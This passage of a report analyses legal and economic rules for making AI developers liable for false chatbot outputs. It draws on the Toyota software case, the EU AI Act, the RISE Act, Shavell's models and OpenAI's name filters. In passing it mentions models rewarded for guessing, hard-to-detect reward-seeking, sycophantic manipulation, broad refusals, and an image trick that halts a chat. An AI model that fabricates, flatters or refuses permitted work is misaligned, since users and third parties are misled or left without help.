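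Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is manageable because courts often relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. The leading example closely resembles the painkiller case. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors at a naval hospital negligently prescribed double the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. Not every court relaxes the proof this way. The approach also helps less when the carelessness was a failure to test, because a test prevents injuries only if someone acts on the result.

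A developer cannot easily blame the model. Choi is unpersuaded by the argument that an unpredictable AI breaks the chain of causation, since the developer chose to release it. A California statute has since barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

### What the Toyota experts proved

Car litigation has shown how jurors can use evidence about software development. In September 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry accelerated out of control and hit a wall in Eufaula, Oklahoma. The crash seriously injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

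Michael Barr, the claimants' software expert, and three colleagues spent about 18 months examining Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr reported more than 80,000 breaches of a set of coding rules for the car industry. Toyota had also broken at least 32% of its own rules, had no system for tracking bugs, and had never reviewed the software on the chip that monitored the main processor.

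These findings suggested that the software probably contained dangerous errors, but not that an error had caused this crash. To make that link, Barr cited vehicle tests showing that if one part of the software stopped running, the throttle could stay open for 30 seconds without any safeguard intervening. He also cited photographs showing no floor mat trapping the pedal, inspections that had found no mechanical fault, and a witness who had described the driver using the brakes. Barr admitted that the exact defect was impossible to identify with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. But he concluded that an undetected software failure had more likely than not caused the crash, which is all the certainty a civil claim requires.

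Barr also proposed a safer design, in which the monitoring chip would restart the main computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. Barr put the extra cost per car at zero, because the chip already had the necessary memory and signals. The burden of the precaution, B in Hand's formula, was therefore little more than the work of writing the code.

In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* shows that Bookout won on product liability but lost on deceit. The jurors also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which allowed them to consider punitive damages. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could set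 an amount.

The verdict lends limited support to Barr's technical conclusions. Barr was working for the claimants, and the case was settled before an appeals court could review it. NASA engineers had earlier studied the software without finding the cause of such crashes, though Barr argued that they had received wrong information about its safeguards. The case is still a useful legal example because the claim was formally about a defective product, and the experts used evidence about Toyota's process to help prove the defect.

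Someone suing an AI developer could test the product more easily than Bookout could. Barr counted over 16 million combinations of software failures in the Camry, far too many to test. Reading a model's billions of numerical parameters would reveal very little, but an expert can ask a chatbot about doses thousands of times and count the errors, provided the developer has kept the version that gave the false answer. But AI developers have no equivalent of the car industry's detailed coding rules. The closest substitute is often a company's own policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Cost is also a problem, since eighteen months of expert work may be worthwhile after a death but not over the roofer's $50,000 contract.

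### Why a developer might avoid testing

A process-based rule that relies on company records gives companies a reason not to create those records. A developer that tests how its chatbot answers questions about doses can use the results to show that it took care. But if the results are bad and it launches anyway, they are also evidence that it knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover what their models do.

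Strict liability would not remove developers' incentive to avoid collecting evidence that their models cause harm. Such evidence would still help claimants prove causation, and evidence of recklessness could still increase the damages. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability may even strengthen the incentive in one respect, because developers would no longer have to worry that a jury will find them careless for not collecting evidence.

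The deterrent to testing is probably weaker for ordinary hallucinations than for less familiar problems such as reward-seeking, which outsiders can rarely detect and no standard practice yet requires developers to measure. Every developer knows that models invent facts, so a jury could easily find a developer careless for not measuring how often its medical chatbot does so. In European product liability cases, a developer that cannot produce test results may also struggle to rebut a presumption of defect.

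Legislators could give developers a stronger financial reason to look for harms. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a liable developer that failed to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or that had not hired credible independent evaluators. But he doubts that changing liability would be enough, and would also legally require developers to investigate their models' risks under independent supervision.

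### Repairs made after the harm

Companies might also hesitate to fix a fault if the repair could be used to prove they were to blame. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the claimant cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If a developer adds a source check after the painkiller case, the injured user therefore cannot use the new check to prove fault.

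The protection has several gaps. A court may admit the repair for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the developer disputes feasibility, proving that a precaution was feasible. DeepSeek's argument that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations would be risky here. If a developer reduced false doses the month after an incident and then told a jury that it could not have done so earlier, the jury might well hear about the repair. Many courts also admit a company's investigation of an incident, because an investigation is not a repair. The rule does not cover improvements by competitors, so a claimant can point to a rival's source check no matter when the rival added it.

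Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the claimant's own injury. Suppose the developer adds a filter in March to block false accusations against the roofer, and in May the chatbot invents a conviction for a plumber. In the roofer's case, the rule treats the filter the same way it would treat a structural fix. But the plumber could use the filter as evidence of carelessness, because it shows that the developer knew about the problem and protected only one firm. A structural fix in March might have prevented the plumber's claim.

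State courts apply their own versions of the rule. California's highest court held in 1974 that the state's version does not exclude evidence of later repairs in strict product liability cases. This matters because people often sue OpenAI in California.

### Duties in the EU's AI Act

Legislators can avoid some of the uncertainty of negligence by writing the required procedures into law. But developers may then be able to follow every procedure and still reward their models for guessing.

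The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The documentation has to explain what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer that rewards a model for guessing might therefore have to disclose the practice to the EU's AI Office on request, but would not have to change it.

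Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". Kierans and colleagues explain that this category is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A severe injury from a false dose might be a reportable incident, but the roofer's cancelled contract almost certainly would not be.

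The act's recitals mention the spread of false content as a possible systemic risk, but the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last category might cover a sycophantic model that manipulated millions of people, but it would not cover a model that sometimes gave a wrong tax answer.

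The act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, which comes closer to what the roofer needs. But this duty does not apply until December 2027 and will not cover most general chatbots. So a developer can probably meet all its current duties under the act without making its chatbot more willing to say "I don't know".

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims use evidence about a company's process. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of a duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. For systems that weren't high-risk, including most chatbots, this presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove.

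The proposal would have eased the problem of the missing safety test, but it would not have created a new duty to be accurate. It defined a duty of care, as quoted by Kierans and colleagues, as a standard of conduct "set by national or Union law", so a developer that rewarded guessing would have been at fault only if some other law prohibited it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so claimants must rely on national rules unless the new product liability directive covers their loss.

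### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Some American bills would protect developers that follow set procedures. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would make a developer immune from civil liability when a licensed professional used its product to serve a client. The immunity would cover false, misleading and fabricated outputs, unless the developer acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

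In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification. The model card describes the model's training data, tests and limitations, and the specification includes its system prompt and the instructions given to human raters. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity for harm the delay caused.

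Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot whether a client's new kitchen is tax-deductible, gets a false answer, and passes it on to the client. If the developer had disclosed that its model often guesses about tax, the client could probably sue only the accountant. If the client had asked the chatbot directly, the bill would give the developer no immunity.

The disclosures would help somewhat, because a developer would be embarrassed to publish a specification that told raters to prefer confident answers, and professionals could choose a more cautious model. But the bill covers instructions for human raters more clearly than it covers an automated grader that rewards guessing. The deadline for reporting a new failure also starts only when the developer discovers it, which gives developers another reason not to look for failures. Because the bill sets no maximum error rate, a developer could disclose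 honestly, keep rewarding guesses, and remain immune.

The bill had no co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows no activity since the bill was referred to a Senate committee in June 2025. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* notes that some states offer or propose safe harbours for companies that follow practices such as the NIST framework. Such safe harbours would have the weakness Choi identified, because a company could document its risk management thoroughly and still accept a high rate of false answers.

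Newer federal proposals mostly concern much larger dangers. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that senators were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If lawmakers defined harm as catastrophe, a developer could satisfy this duty without examining its model's answers about roofers.

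In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The roofer, who never used the chatbot, is a third party. But the draft deals with harm caused by AI agents, so it would help the roofer only if its final wording also covered a chatbot's false statements and the financial losses they cause.

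## Which rule gives a developer the stronger reason to fix the cause?

Even a well-drafted duty of care improves a chatbot only if complying costs the developer less than paying for the consequences. In the basic model economists use to compare liability rules, a company adds the cost of each precaution to the damages it expects to pay afterwards, and picks the option with the lowest total. Real developers also worry about their reputation and their customers, but leaving those motives out makes the law's effect easier to see.

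### Precautions that no court would check

The standard comparison is Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In its simplest version, only the company can prevent harm, and it always pays when the law makes it liable. Under strict liability, the company has a reason to take every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs, even one that no court would hear about. Under negligence, it owes nothing once it meets the standard of care, so it has no reason to spend money on precautions the standard leaves out.

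Courts leave things out because they cannot observe or judge them. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example that a court can establish a driver's speed but not how often the driver looked in the mirror. The 1980 article mentions research into safer technology as another likely omission, which is closer to an AI developer's position. To decide whether a developer should have looked for a better way to train its model to abstain, a court would have to estimate, from what was known years earlier, how likely the research was to succeed and how valuable success would have been. Shavell's later work adds that a company may pass up a promising line of research if it expects courts never to learn of the opportunity. Starting the research could create evidence that the opportunity existed.

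Negligence also does less to limit how much of a risky activity a company carries on. In Shavell's notation, a company that engages in an activity at level y, with care x, gets a benefit a(x, y) and causes expected harm of y × l(x). The best outcome for society is the one that maximises:

a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, so maximising its own profit also maximises social welfare, and it chooses the right amount of both care and activity. Under negligence, a company that takes due care pays no damages, so it ignores the harm that remains and does too much of the activity. In Shavell's example, if a taxi firm's drivers take due care, fares do not include the cost of the accidents that still happen, so people take too many taxis.

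For a chatbot, the activity might be answering questions about local firms. Suppose the developer has taken every sensible precaution, and the answers still cause $8 million of harm a year and earn the developer $5 million. Under negligence, the developer would keep offering them. Under strict liability, if it paid for all the harm, it would lose $3 million a year and stop. Stopping is the right decision if the answers' total value to everyone, including the developer, is only $5 million a year, but that is a large assumption.

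When the victims are customers, the case for strict liability also depends on how well they know the risk. Customers who know how risky each company's product is will pay more for a safer one, so Shavell finds that companies take the right precautions even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, a careful company gets no reward from them for its care, so the law has to provide the incentive. If they misjudge even the average, they buy too much or too little under negligence, and only strict liability, with a defence against careless customers, gives the right result. The user who trusted a chatbot about painkillers probably misjudged even the average risk, while a hospital that studies published error rates might know how risky each product is.

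Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* raises the possibility that chatbots will improve quickly enough to make legal intervention unnecessary. That is more plausible for harm to paying users than for harm to strangers. The roofing firm never bought anything from the developer, so it cannot take its business elsewhere.

### A filter or retraining

The argument for strict liability is much weaker when a developer expects to pay for only part of the harm. Suppose a chatbot's false accusations will do $20 million of harm over the next year. The developer can install a filter for $0.5 million, which leaves $16 million of harm, or retrain the model for $6 million, which leaves $8 million. It can choose one or neither.

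Retraining is best for society. The precaution and the remaining harm together cost $14 million with retraining, $16.5 million with a filter and $20 million if the developer does nothing.

Let e be the enforcement share, the fraction of the harm that a liable developer would actually have to pay for. Under strict liability, a developer expects to spend 0.5 + 16e, in millions of dollars, if it installs the filter and 6 + 8e if it retrains. Retraining costs $5.5 million more and saves 8e in damages, so it is cheaper overall only if e is above about 0.69. If e is below 0.125, even the filter costs more than it saves.

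Under negligence, the result depends on which precaution the court requires and on what a careless developer has to pay for.

| Rule | Developer's cost with a filter ($m) | Developer's cost with retraining ($m) | It retrains if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.5 + 16e | 6 + 8e | e is above 0.69 |
| Negligence, and a filter is enough | 0.5 | 6 | Never |
| Negligence requiring retraining, with liability for all remaining harm | 0.5 + 16e | 6 | e is above 0.34 |
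| Negligence requiring retraining, with liability only for harm that retraining would have prevented | 0.5 + 8e | 6 | e is above 0.69 |

If courts judged a developer only by how it responded to complaints, they would probably be satisfied with a filter. The developer would then have no legal reason to retrain the model, even if every victim sued.

A court that requires retraining can give the developer a stronger incentive to retrain than strict liability does. Once the developer spends $6 million on retraining, it owes nothing for the $8 million of harm that remains. Under strict liability, retraining would reduce what the developer owes, but it would still have to pay that $8 million. On these figures the court would be right to require retraining under Learned Hand's test, because the extra $5.5 million prevents $8 million of harm. But the judge or jury would need to know that retraining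 was possible, what it cost and how well it worked, while under strict liability only the developer needs to know this.

### The fence around the stadium

The threshold of 0.34 is based on the assumption that a careless developer pays for all the harm its chatbot does. Under negligence law, the developer would normally pay only for losses that claimants show its carelessness caused. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Forseeability*, illustrates this with an example from Kahan's *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989). A stadium should have a 10-foot fence, but its owner builds a 9-foot one. The owner is liable if a ball flies over at 9.5 feet and hits someone, but not if it flies over at 12 feet, because a 10-foot fence would not have stopped it either.

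In the same way, a developer that chose a filter when it should have retrained its model would pay only for accusations that retraining would have prevented. Those accusations account for $8 million of the remaining $16 million, assuming that retraining would also have stopped everything the filter stops. The developer's expected damages fall from 16e to 8e, and the threshold returns to 0.69. Compared with strict liability, this rule lowers the developer's expected damages by 8e whichever option it chooses, so it makes the same choice under both rules at every value of e.

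If every victim recovered damages (e = 1), the causation rule would make no difference to the decision. A developer that should have retrained would owe at least $8.5 million if it didn't, so it would spend the $6 million on retraining either way. The rule matters because enforcement is incomplete, as it normally is for false accusations.

The burden of proof could weaken the incentive further. After the filter, retraining would have prevented exactly half of the remaining harm. If nobody can tell which accusations retraining would have prevented, each claimant has a 50% chance of having been harmed by the developer's carelessness. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so every claim would fail. If the developer had done nothing, retraining would have prevented $12 million of the $20 million in harm, or 60%, and every claim could have succeeded. So by spending $0.5 million on a filter,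 the developer would escape all liability to the people the filter did not protect.

Ben-Shahar describes this as a problem of "recurring misses", a term from the legal scholar Saul Levmore. Under the alternative, proportional liability, each claimant would recover half of the loss. The court in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) took a similar approach to manufacturers of the drug DES, making each liable for a share of every victim's loss equal to its market share. For the chatbot, proportional liability would bring the developer's expected damages back to 8e. A court that relaxed the proof of causation, as in the *Zuchowicz* case about a double dose, could go further and restore the threshold of 0.34.

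The table also makes negligence look better than it may be in practice, because it uses the same enforcement share, e, for every rule. Claimants have to prove more under negligence, so fewer will sue and fewer will win. If this halves the enforcement share, a developer that would pay for 69% of the harm under strict liability pays for about 34% under negligence, and the stricter negligence rule loses its advantage.

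### Multiplying damages

The enforcement share for chatbots is unknown, but it could easily be small. If victims discover 40% of the harm, sue over 30% of what they discover and win 70% of what they sue over, the developer pays for about 8% of the harm. On the figures above, strict liability would then not make even a filter worth its cost to the developer.

One remedy follows from Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. The company in that model chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise:

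x + p(x) × e × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, h is the harm it would do, y is the value of the company's assets and e is the chance of a lawsuit, for which Shavell uses a different symbol. If courts award h/e instead of h, and the company can afford it, e cancels out and the company minimises x + p(x) × h, the full cost to society.

In the filter example, if the developer would otherwise pay for a quarter of the harm, courts would multiply each award by four. The developer's expected costs would then be $20 million for doing nothing, $16.5 million for a filter and $14 million for retraining, so it would retrain. The result is the same for any value of e, as long as courts multiply by 1/e.

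Estimating e is difficult because it depends on unreported harm. To estimate it, a court could compare the number of claims with the number of false accusations that the thousand-firm test implies. *Gertz*'s limits on punitive damages would also be an obstacle in American defamation cases about matters of public concern.

The enforcement share also differs between victims, and a filter protects those most likely to sue. Suppose $4 million of the $20 million falls on firms that notice, complain and always recover. The other $16 million falls on firms that hardly ever find out, and the developer pays for 5% of it. Its expected damages are $4 million plus $0.8 million, so the overall enforcement share, e, is 0.24. A filter for the firms that complain would cut the developer's total bill to $1.3 million. If it instead retrained the model and cut the harm to both groups by 60%, it would spend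 about $7.9 million in total.

Multiplying damages by 1/0.24, or about 4.2, would not change the developer's choice, because the filter would cost about $3.8 million in total and retraining $14 million. That multiplier is based on the average victim, but the filter leaves only victims who rarely sue, for whom the right multiplier is 20. Courts would have to recalculate it from the harm that remains after the filter, not from how often people sued in the past. The main economic reason to expect output patches is that they are cheap and remove the victims most likely to sue.

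### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot pay more than it owns. If a start-up has $5 million and every victim of its chatbot sues, it loses $5 million whether the harm is $20 million or $8 million, so neither precaution saves it anything. Under strict liability with full enforcement, retraining would be its cheapest option only if it had more than $14 million. Under negligence that required retraining, $6 million would be enough, because retraining would remove its liability instead of only reducing it.

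Multiplied damages could make this problem worse, depending on how the victims sue. If thousands of firms each have a small claim and one in ten sues, tenfold awards add up to roughly the total harm. But if all the victims join a single lawsuit with a one in ten chance of success, the developer would have to pay ten times the total harm if it lost. The largest AI companies might survive such an award, but a small company that runs a chatbot on somebody else's model probably would not.

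### Refusing to answer

The developer could also make the chatbot refuse every question about criminal records. Suppose this prevents all $20 million of harm but costs the developer $7 million in lost business. Users also lose useful answers, such as accurate warnings about dishonest roofers, worth $13 million to them. Refusing then costs society $20 million, as much as doing nothing.

Under strict liability, the developer ignores the users' $13 million. It installs the filter if e is between 0.125 and about 0.41, and refuses to answer if e is higher. It never retrains. Multiplying damages by 1/e would lead it to refuse at every level of enforcement, because refusing would cost it $7 million and retraining would cost it $14 million. If a quarter of victims recovered, the multiplier would therefore lead the developer to refuse, which costs society $20 million, instead of installing the filter,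 which costs $16.5 million.

A negligence rule that required retraining would do better here. Retraining would cost the developer $6 million, which is less than refusing would cost, and would end its liability. These results depend on the chosen figures. The developer would refuse under either rule if refusing cost only $5 million, and would never refuse if it cost more than $14 million. But the results illustrate Ramakrishnan's concern that developers collect only part of the benefit of their models. They also show why Shavell's favourable result for strict liability may not apply to chatbots, since in Shavell's model whoever decides how much of the activity to carry on also receives its benefits.

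Uncertainty about the law can cause over-caution too. Shavell (2002) compares this over-caution with defensive medicine, in which doctors order excessive care because they cannot predict what a court will expect of them. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that when courts make mistakes, even safe companies face the risk of lawsuits, and some abandon activities that would have benefited other people. They suggest that a regulator could assess in advance how risky companies are and set safety standards accordingly. Compliance would reduce or remove a company's liability.

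This is probably the best economic argument for a safe harbour, but it applies only if the standard makes the product safer. The RISE Act's disclosure duties would not guarantee that.

### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), the choice between lawsuits and safety rules depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the risks, whether companies can pay for the harm they do, how likely they are to escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

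Developers know far more than regulators about their own models, and the largest can pay for most of the harm that misleading AI outputs cause. Both facts favour liability. But many victims of false accusations never learn of them, which favours regulation. Running costs probably favour regulation too, at least for small losses, because a regulator can run one test of a chatbot on behalf of thousands of firms, while the roofer's $50,000 claim might need its own expert.

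In Shavell's formal model, from the other 1983 paper, companies under liability adjust their precautions to the harm they might do, but take too few because some of them escape paying. Companies cannot escape regulation, but the regulator does not know how much harm each might do, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for some and too lenient for others.

Suppose the regulator required every developer to retrain. This would be ideal for the developer in the main example. But a smaller developer's chatbot might do only $5 million of harm, which a filter would reduce to $4 million and retraining to $2 million. If the precautions cost the same as before, the total cost of harm and precaution would be $8 million with retraining and $4.5 million with a filter, so the rule would waste $3.5 million.

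Shavell therefore usually favours using both. The regulator sets a standard somewhat lower than it would choose if there were no lawsuits, and the threat of liability leads the riskiest companies to do more than the standard requires. But if companies escape liability often enough, none goes beyond the standard and lawsuits add nothing. The 5% enforcement share for the silent victims above might well be low enough for this to happen.

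Combining regulation with liability can also cause problems if courts treat a breach of the regulation as the basis for liability. Sarel argues that companies may then over-comply with the regulation to avoid being sued as well. The EU's product liability directive similarly presumes a defect after a breach of safety rules. For a chatbot, over-compliance might mean refusing more questions.

A tax can also make up for missing lawsuits. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only for harm that might not lead to a lawsuit. In the filter example, where liability is enforced for a quarter of the harm, the state could tax the developer on the other three quarters. A developer that retrained would pay $6 million for retraining, $2 million in damages and $6 million in tax, again a total of $14 million.

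If the state set a tax on expected harm by testing the chatbot on randomly chosen firms, the developer could not escape it by silencing the people who complain, as it could with a multiplier. But the state would have to put a price on the expected harm, which courts avoid by waiting for actual losses. The tax would also encourage refusals, as strict liability does.

### When a professional can check the answer

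In all of these examples, only the developer can prevent harm. But sometimes a user can check the answer before anyone relies on it. A doctor might look up a study that the AI cites, and a lawyer might confirm that a precedent exists. If the law makes the developer pay for all of the harm, these professionals have less reason to check.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model this trade-off in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. An expert chooses between a safe option, which brings no extra benefit and harms nobody, and a risky one, such as surgery, which is worth V to the expert. With probability q, the risky option turns out badly. A third party, such as the patient, then suffers harm H, which is larger than V, and the expert loses d through damage to their reputation.

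Before choosing, the expert can buy advice from an AI system. With probability ρ, the system is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise, it hallucinates and its advice is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay k for a check that detects a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm.

The developer can spend money to raise ρ above a baseline that everyone knows. The expert, whom the paper calls the operator, sees the price of the system but not this spending. If the expert is liable for the harm, the developer invests nothing, because it cannot charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see and it pays no damages if it leaves ρ at the baseline. But the expert bears the full consequences of the decision and so checks exactly when checking is worthwhile for society.

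If the developer is liable, it does invest. When the expert does not check, the patient suffers harm if the risky option is a bad one, the AI hallucinates and the coin toss comes out in favour of the risky option. The developer's expected damages are therefore:

q × (1 − ρ)/2 × H

Each unit of extra reliability saves the developer qH/2, so the developer invests until another unit would cost more than that. If the expert does check, only the hallucinations the expert misses cause harm, and the saving falls to (1 − m)qH/2. The developer therefore has less reason to prevent errors when the expert catches more of them.

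The paper illustrates this with V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. A liable expert ignores the AI if its reliability is below about 14%, checks favourable advice between 14% and 89%, and trusts it without checking above 89%. An expert who isn't liable never checks, because the risk to reputation is too small. The table follows from the paper's formulas. "Joint gain" is the combined expected profit of the expert and the developer after compensating the victim in full, so it also measures the benefit to society.

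| Baseline reliability | Expert's behaviour if liable | Joint gain if the expert is liable | Reliability after a liable developer invests | Joint gain if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Checks | 1.12 | 63% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Checks | 2.04 | 89% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Trusts the AI | 2.36 | 98% | 2.60 |

The better rule changes at a baseline of about 65%. Below that, the expert's checks prevent more harm than the developer's investment would. Above it, there are fewer errors for the expert to find, and the investment is worth more. (An AI that is 65% reliable in this sense gives correct advice about 82% of the time, because half of its hallucinations happen to be right.)

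### What the model's propositions say

Proposition 1 concerns experts with a great deal of reputation to lose. When the developer has to pay the damages, such an expert may become reckless, but may also become too cautious. If reliability is low, an expert who is liable may choose the safe option, while one who isn't may take the risk of using the AI and then check its advice to protect their own reputation, which leads to too much checking. In other cases, an expert who isn't liable knows they won't check the advice later, so they avoid the AI altogether for fear of a public failure. A patient may then miss an operation that checked advice would have supported.

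Proposition 2 compares the two rules when the developer's investment is included. Making the expert liable can be better only if checking is worth its cost and baseline reliability is in the middle range, where a liable expert would check. Once the baseline is high enough, making the developer liable is always better, so the best rule can change as the technology improves.

Some improvements have perverse effects, according to Proposition 3. If experts become better at detecting hallucinations, the developer may cut its investment too much. If reputation matters more to experts, they may refuse to follow an AI that isn't reliable enough, and the developer may then give up improving it. Even a better baseline can reduce total profits by leading experts to stop checking too early.

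Proposition 4 adds a compromise, under which the developer is liable if the expert checked the advice and the expert is liable otherwise. This combines a process-based rule for the expert with an outcome-based rule for the developer. With this option available, making the expert liable in every case can be best only if checking is worthwhile, baseline reliability is in the middle range, the expert has little reputation at stake, and a court cannot verify what the check found.

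The compromise has two weaknesses. Experts may check advice just to pass on the liability, which wastes effort. Also, once the AI is good enough that nobody checks it, the developer never pays and so stops investing, which makes ordinary developer liability the better rule again.

For an answer about refunds on an airline's website, the model supports holding the airline liable, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*, because the airline can check the answer accurately and with little effort. In the roofing firm's case, the model supports holding the developer liable, because the homeowner has little reason to check for the roofer's sake and courts are unlikely to make homeowners pay for believing a chatbot.

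### The assumptions behind the result

The case for developer liability depends above all on the developer's investment in reliability being hidden. De Chiara and colleagues show that if everyone could see how reliable the AI was, making the expert liable would be ideal. The expert would pay more for a better system, and the developer would improve it to earn the higher price. Public benchmarks make reliability easier to see, but they do not measure every kind of error. A hospital can compare published hallucination rates, but there are no published figures yet for how often each model invents criminal convictions, which a home-repair website would need to know.

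The model also assumes that victims always recover in full. If only a quarter of them did, the developer's reward for each unit of extra reliability would fall from 3 to 0.75 in the illustration, and a liable expert would become less careful too. Another assumption is that both parties can afford to pay. The paper cites Hay and Spier, who found that it may be desirable to make a manufacturer liable for whatever its customer cannot pay. That rule would suit small websites that run on a large company's AI model.

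The model has only one developer, so it leaves out competition. It also assumes that the expert is perfectly rational and knows the odds, which may not fit a busy doctor. Reliability is a single number that the developer raises by spending money, and the model does not distinguish between spending on a filter and spending on retraining. It therefore shows that a liable developer would have a reason to reduce the harm it expects to pay for, but not that the developer would fix the cause. The earlier example shows how a filter can reduce that harm.

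### Splitting the bill

One rule encourages investment and the other encourages checking, so one option is to divide the damages between the developer and the expert. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert bear a larger share improves checking but reduces investment, so the best division depends on whether checking or investment matters more. They don't recommend a particular split.

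An even split can be worse than either extreme. With the paper's illustrative figures, the expert checks only if they bear more than about 51% of the damages. At 50%, they never check, and the developer's reward for better reliability is half what it would be under full developer liability. From a baseline of 50%, the joint gain is about 0.84, compared with 1.12 if the expert bears all the damages and 0.99 if the developer does. Other figures would give other results, but splitting the damages evenly does not reliably produce half of the benefit.

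Joint and several liability under the EU's product liability directive protects the victim if one company is insolvent. But the companies' incentives depend on how they then divide the cost between themselves, which they may settle in a contract.

Such contracts can also improve incentives. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. They suggest that the promise could attract customers and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. A similar promise about false accusations would give deployers a reason to believe in improvements they cannot see, because the developer would have to pay if the improvements were not real.

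## What have developers done after complaints, and what do other industries show?

Economic theory predicts that a developer facing few lawsuits will choose a cheap filter that protects the people most likely to complain. OpenAI's best-documented response to false accusations made by its models fits that prediction, though the company has never fully explained the response.

### Names that ended the conversation

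In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and instead produced an error message and closed the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that two law professors' names had the same effect anywhere in a prompt, and that asking for Mayer's name backwards did not avoid the problem. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five names that still triggered the error and attributed the error to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it.

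| Blocked name | Complaint or legal threat mentioned in press reports |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood, an Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley, a law professor | Wrote publicly about an invented sexual harassment scandal, but did not sue |
| Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor | None, and he denies asking for a block |
| David Faber, a television journalist | None |
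| Guido Scorza, then a board member of Italy's data protection authority | None |
| David Mayer, a name many people share | None, and OpenAI called the block a mistake and removed it |

Hood's case is the clearest. He had exposed the bribery, and he gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements, and according to Ars Technica, the first name filter may have appeared then. The reasons for the other blocks are less certain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed Ars Technica's explanation as speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter defended it in the comments. An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI, but his name was not among those blocked, so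 a lawsuit did not automatically lead to a block.

The filter protected Hood from one kind of falsehood, but it also removed every true statement about him. Turley (2024) complained in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that users had received an error message about him for more than a year. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The block also created a security problem. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that someone could stop a chat by hiding the name in faint letters in an image.

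The filter did not apply to businesses using OpenAI's models through its programming interface. Even if the roofing firm had obtained such a block, a home-repair website built on the same model could still have repeated the false claim of a conviction.

Google restricted its Gemini chatbot more broadly, making it decline questions about elections and political candidates. Columbia Journalism Review cites this as an example of the self-censorship that liability might encourage, but does not show that fear of lawsuits caused the restriction.

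### A right to accurate personal data

European data protection law lets people complain about a false answer without suing for defamation. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The accuracy requirement is an outcome standard, while "every reasonable step" concerns the company's process. The GDPR protects living people, so it would cover an invented criminal conviction attributed to the roofing firm's owner, but not one attributed to the firm.

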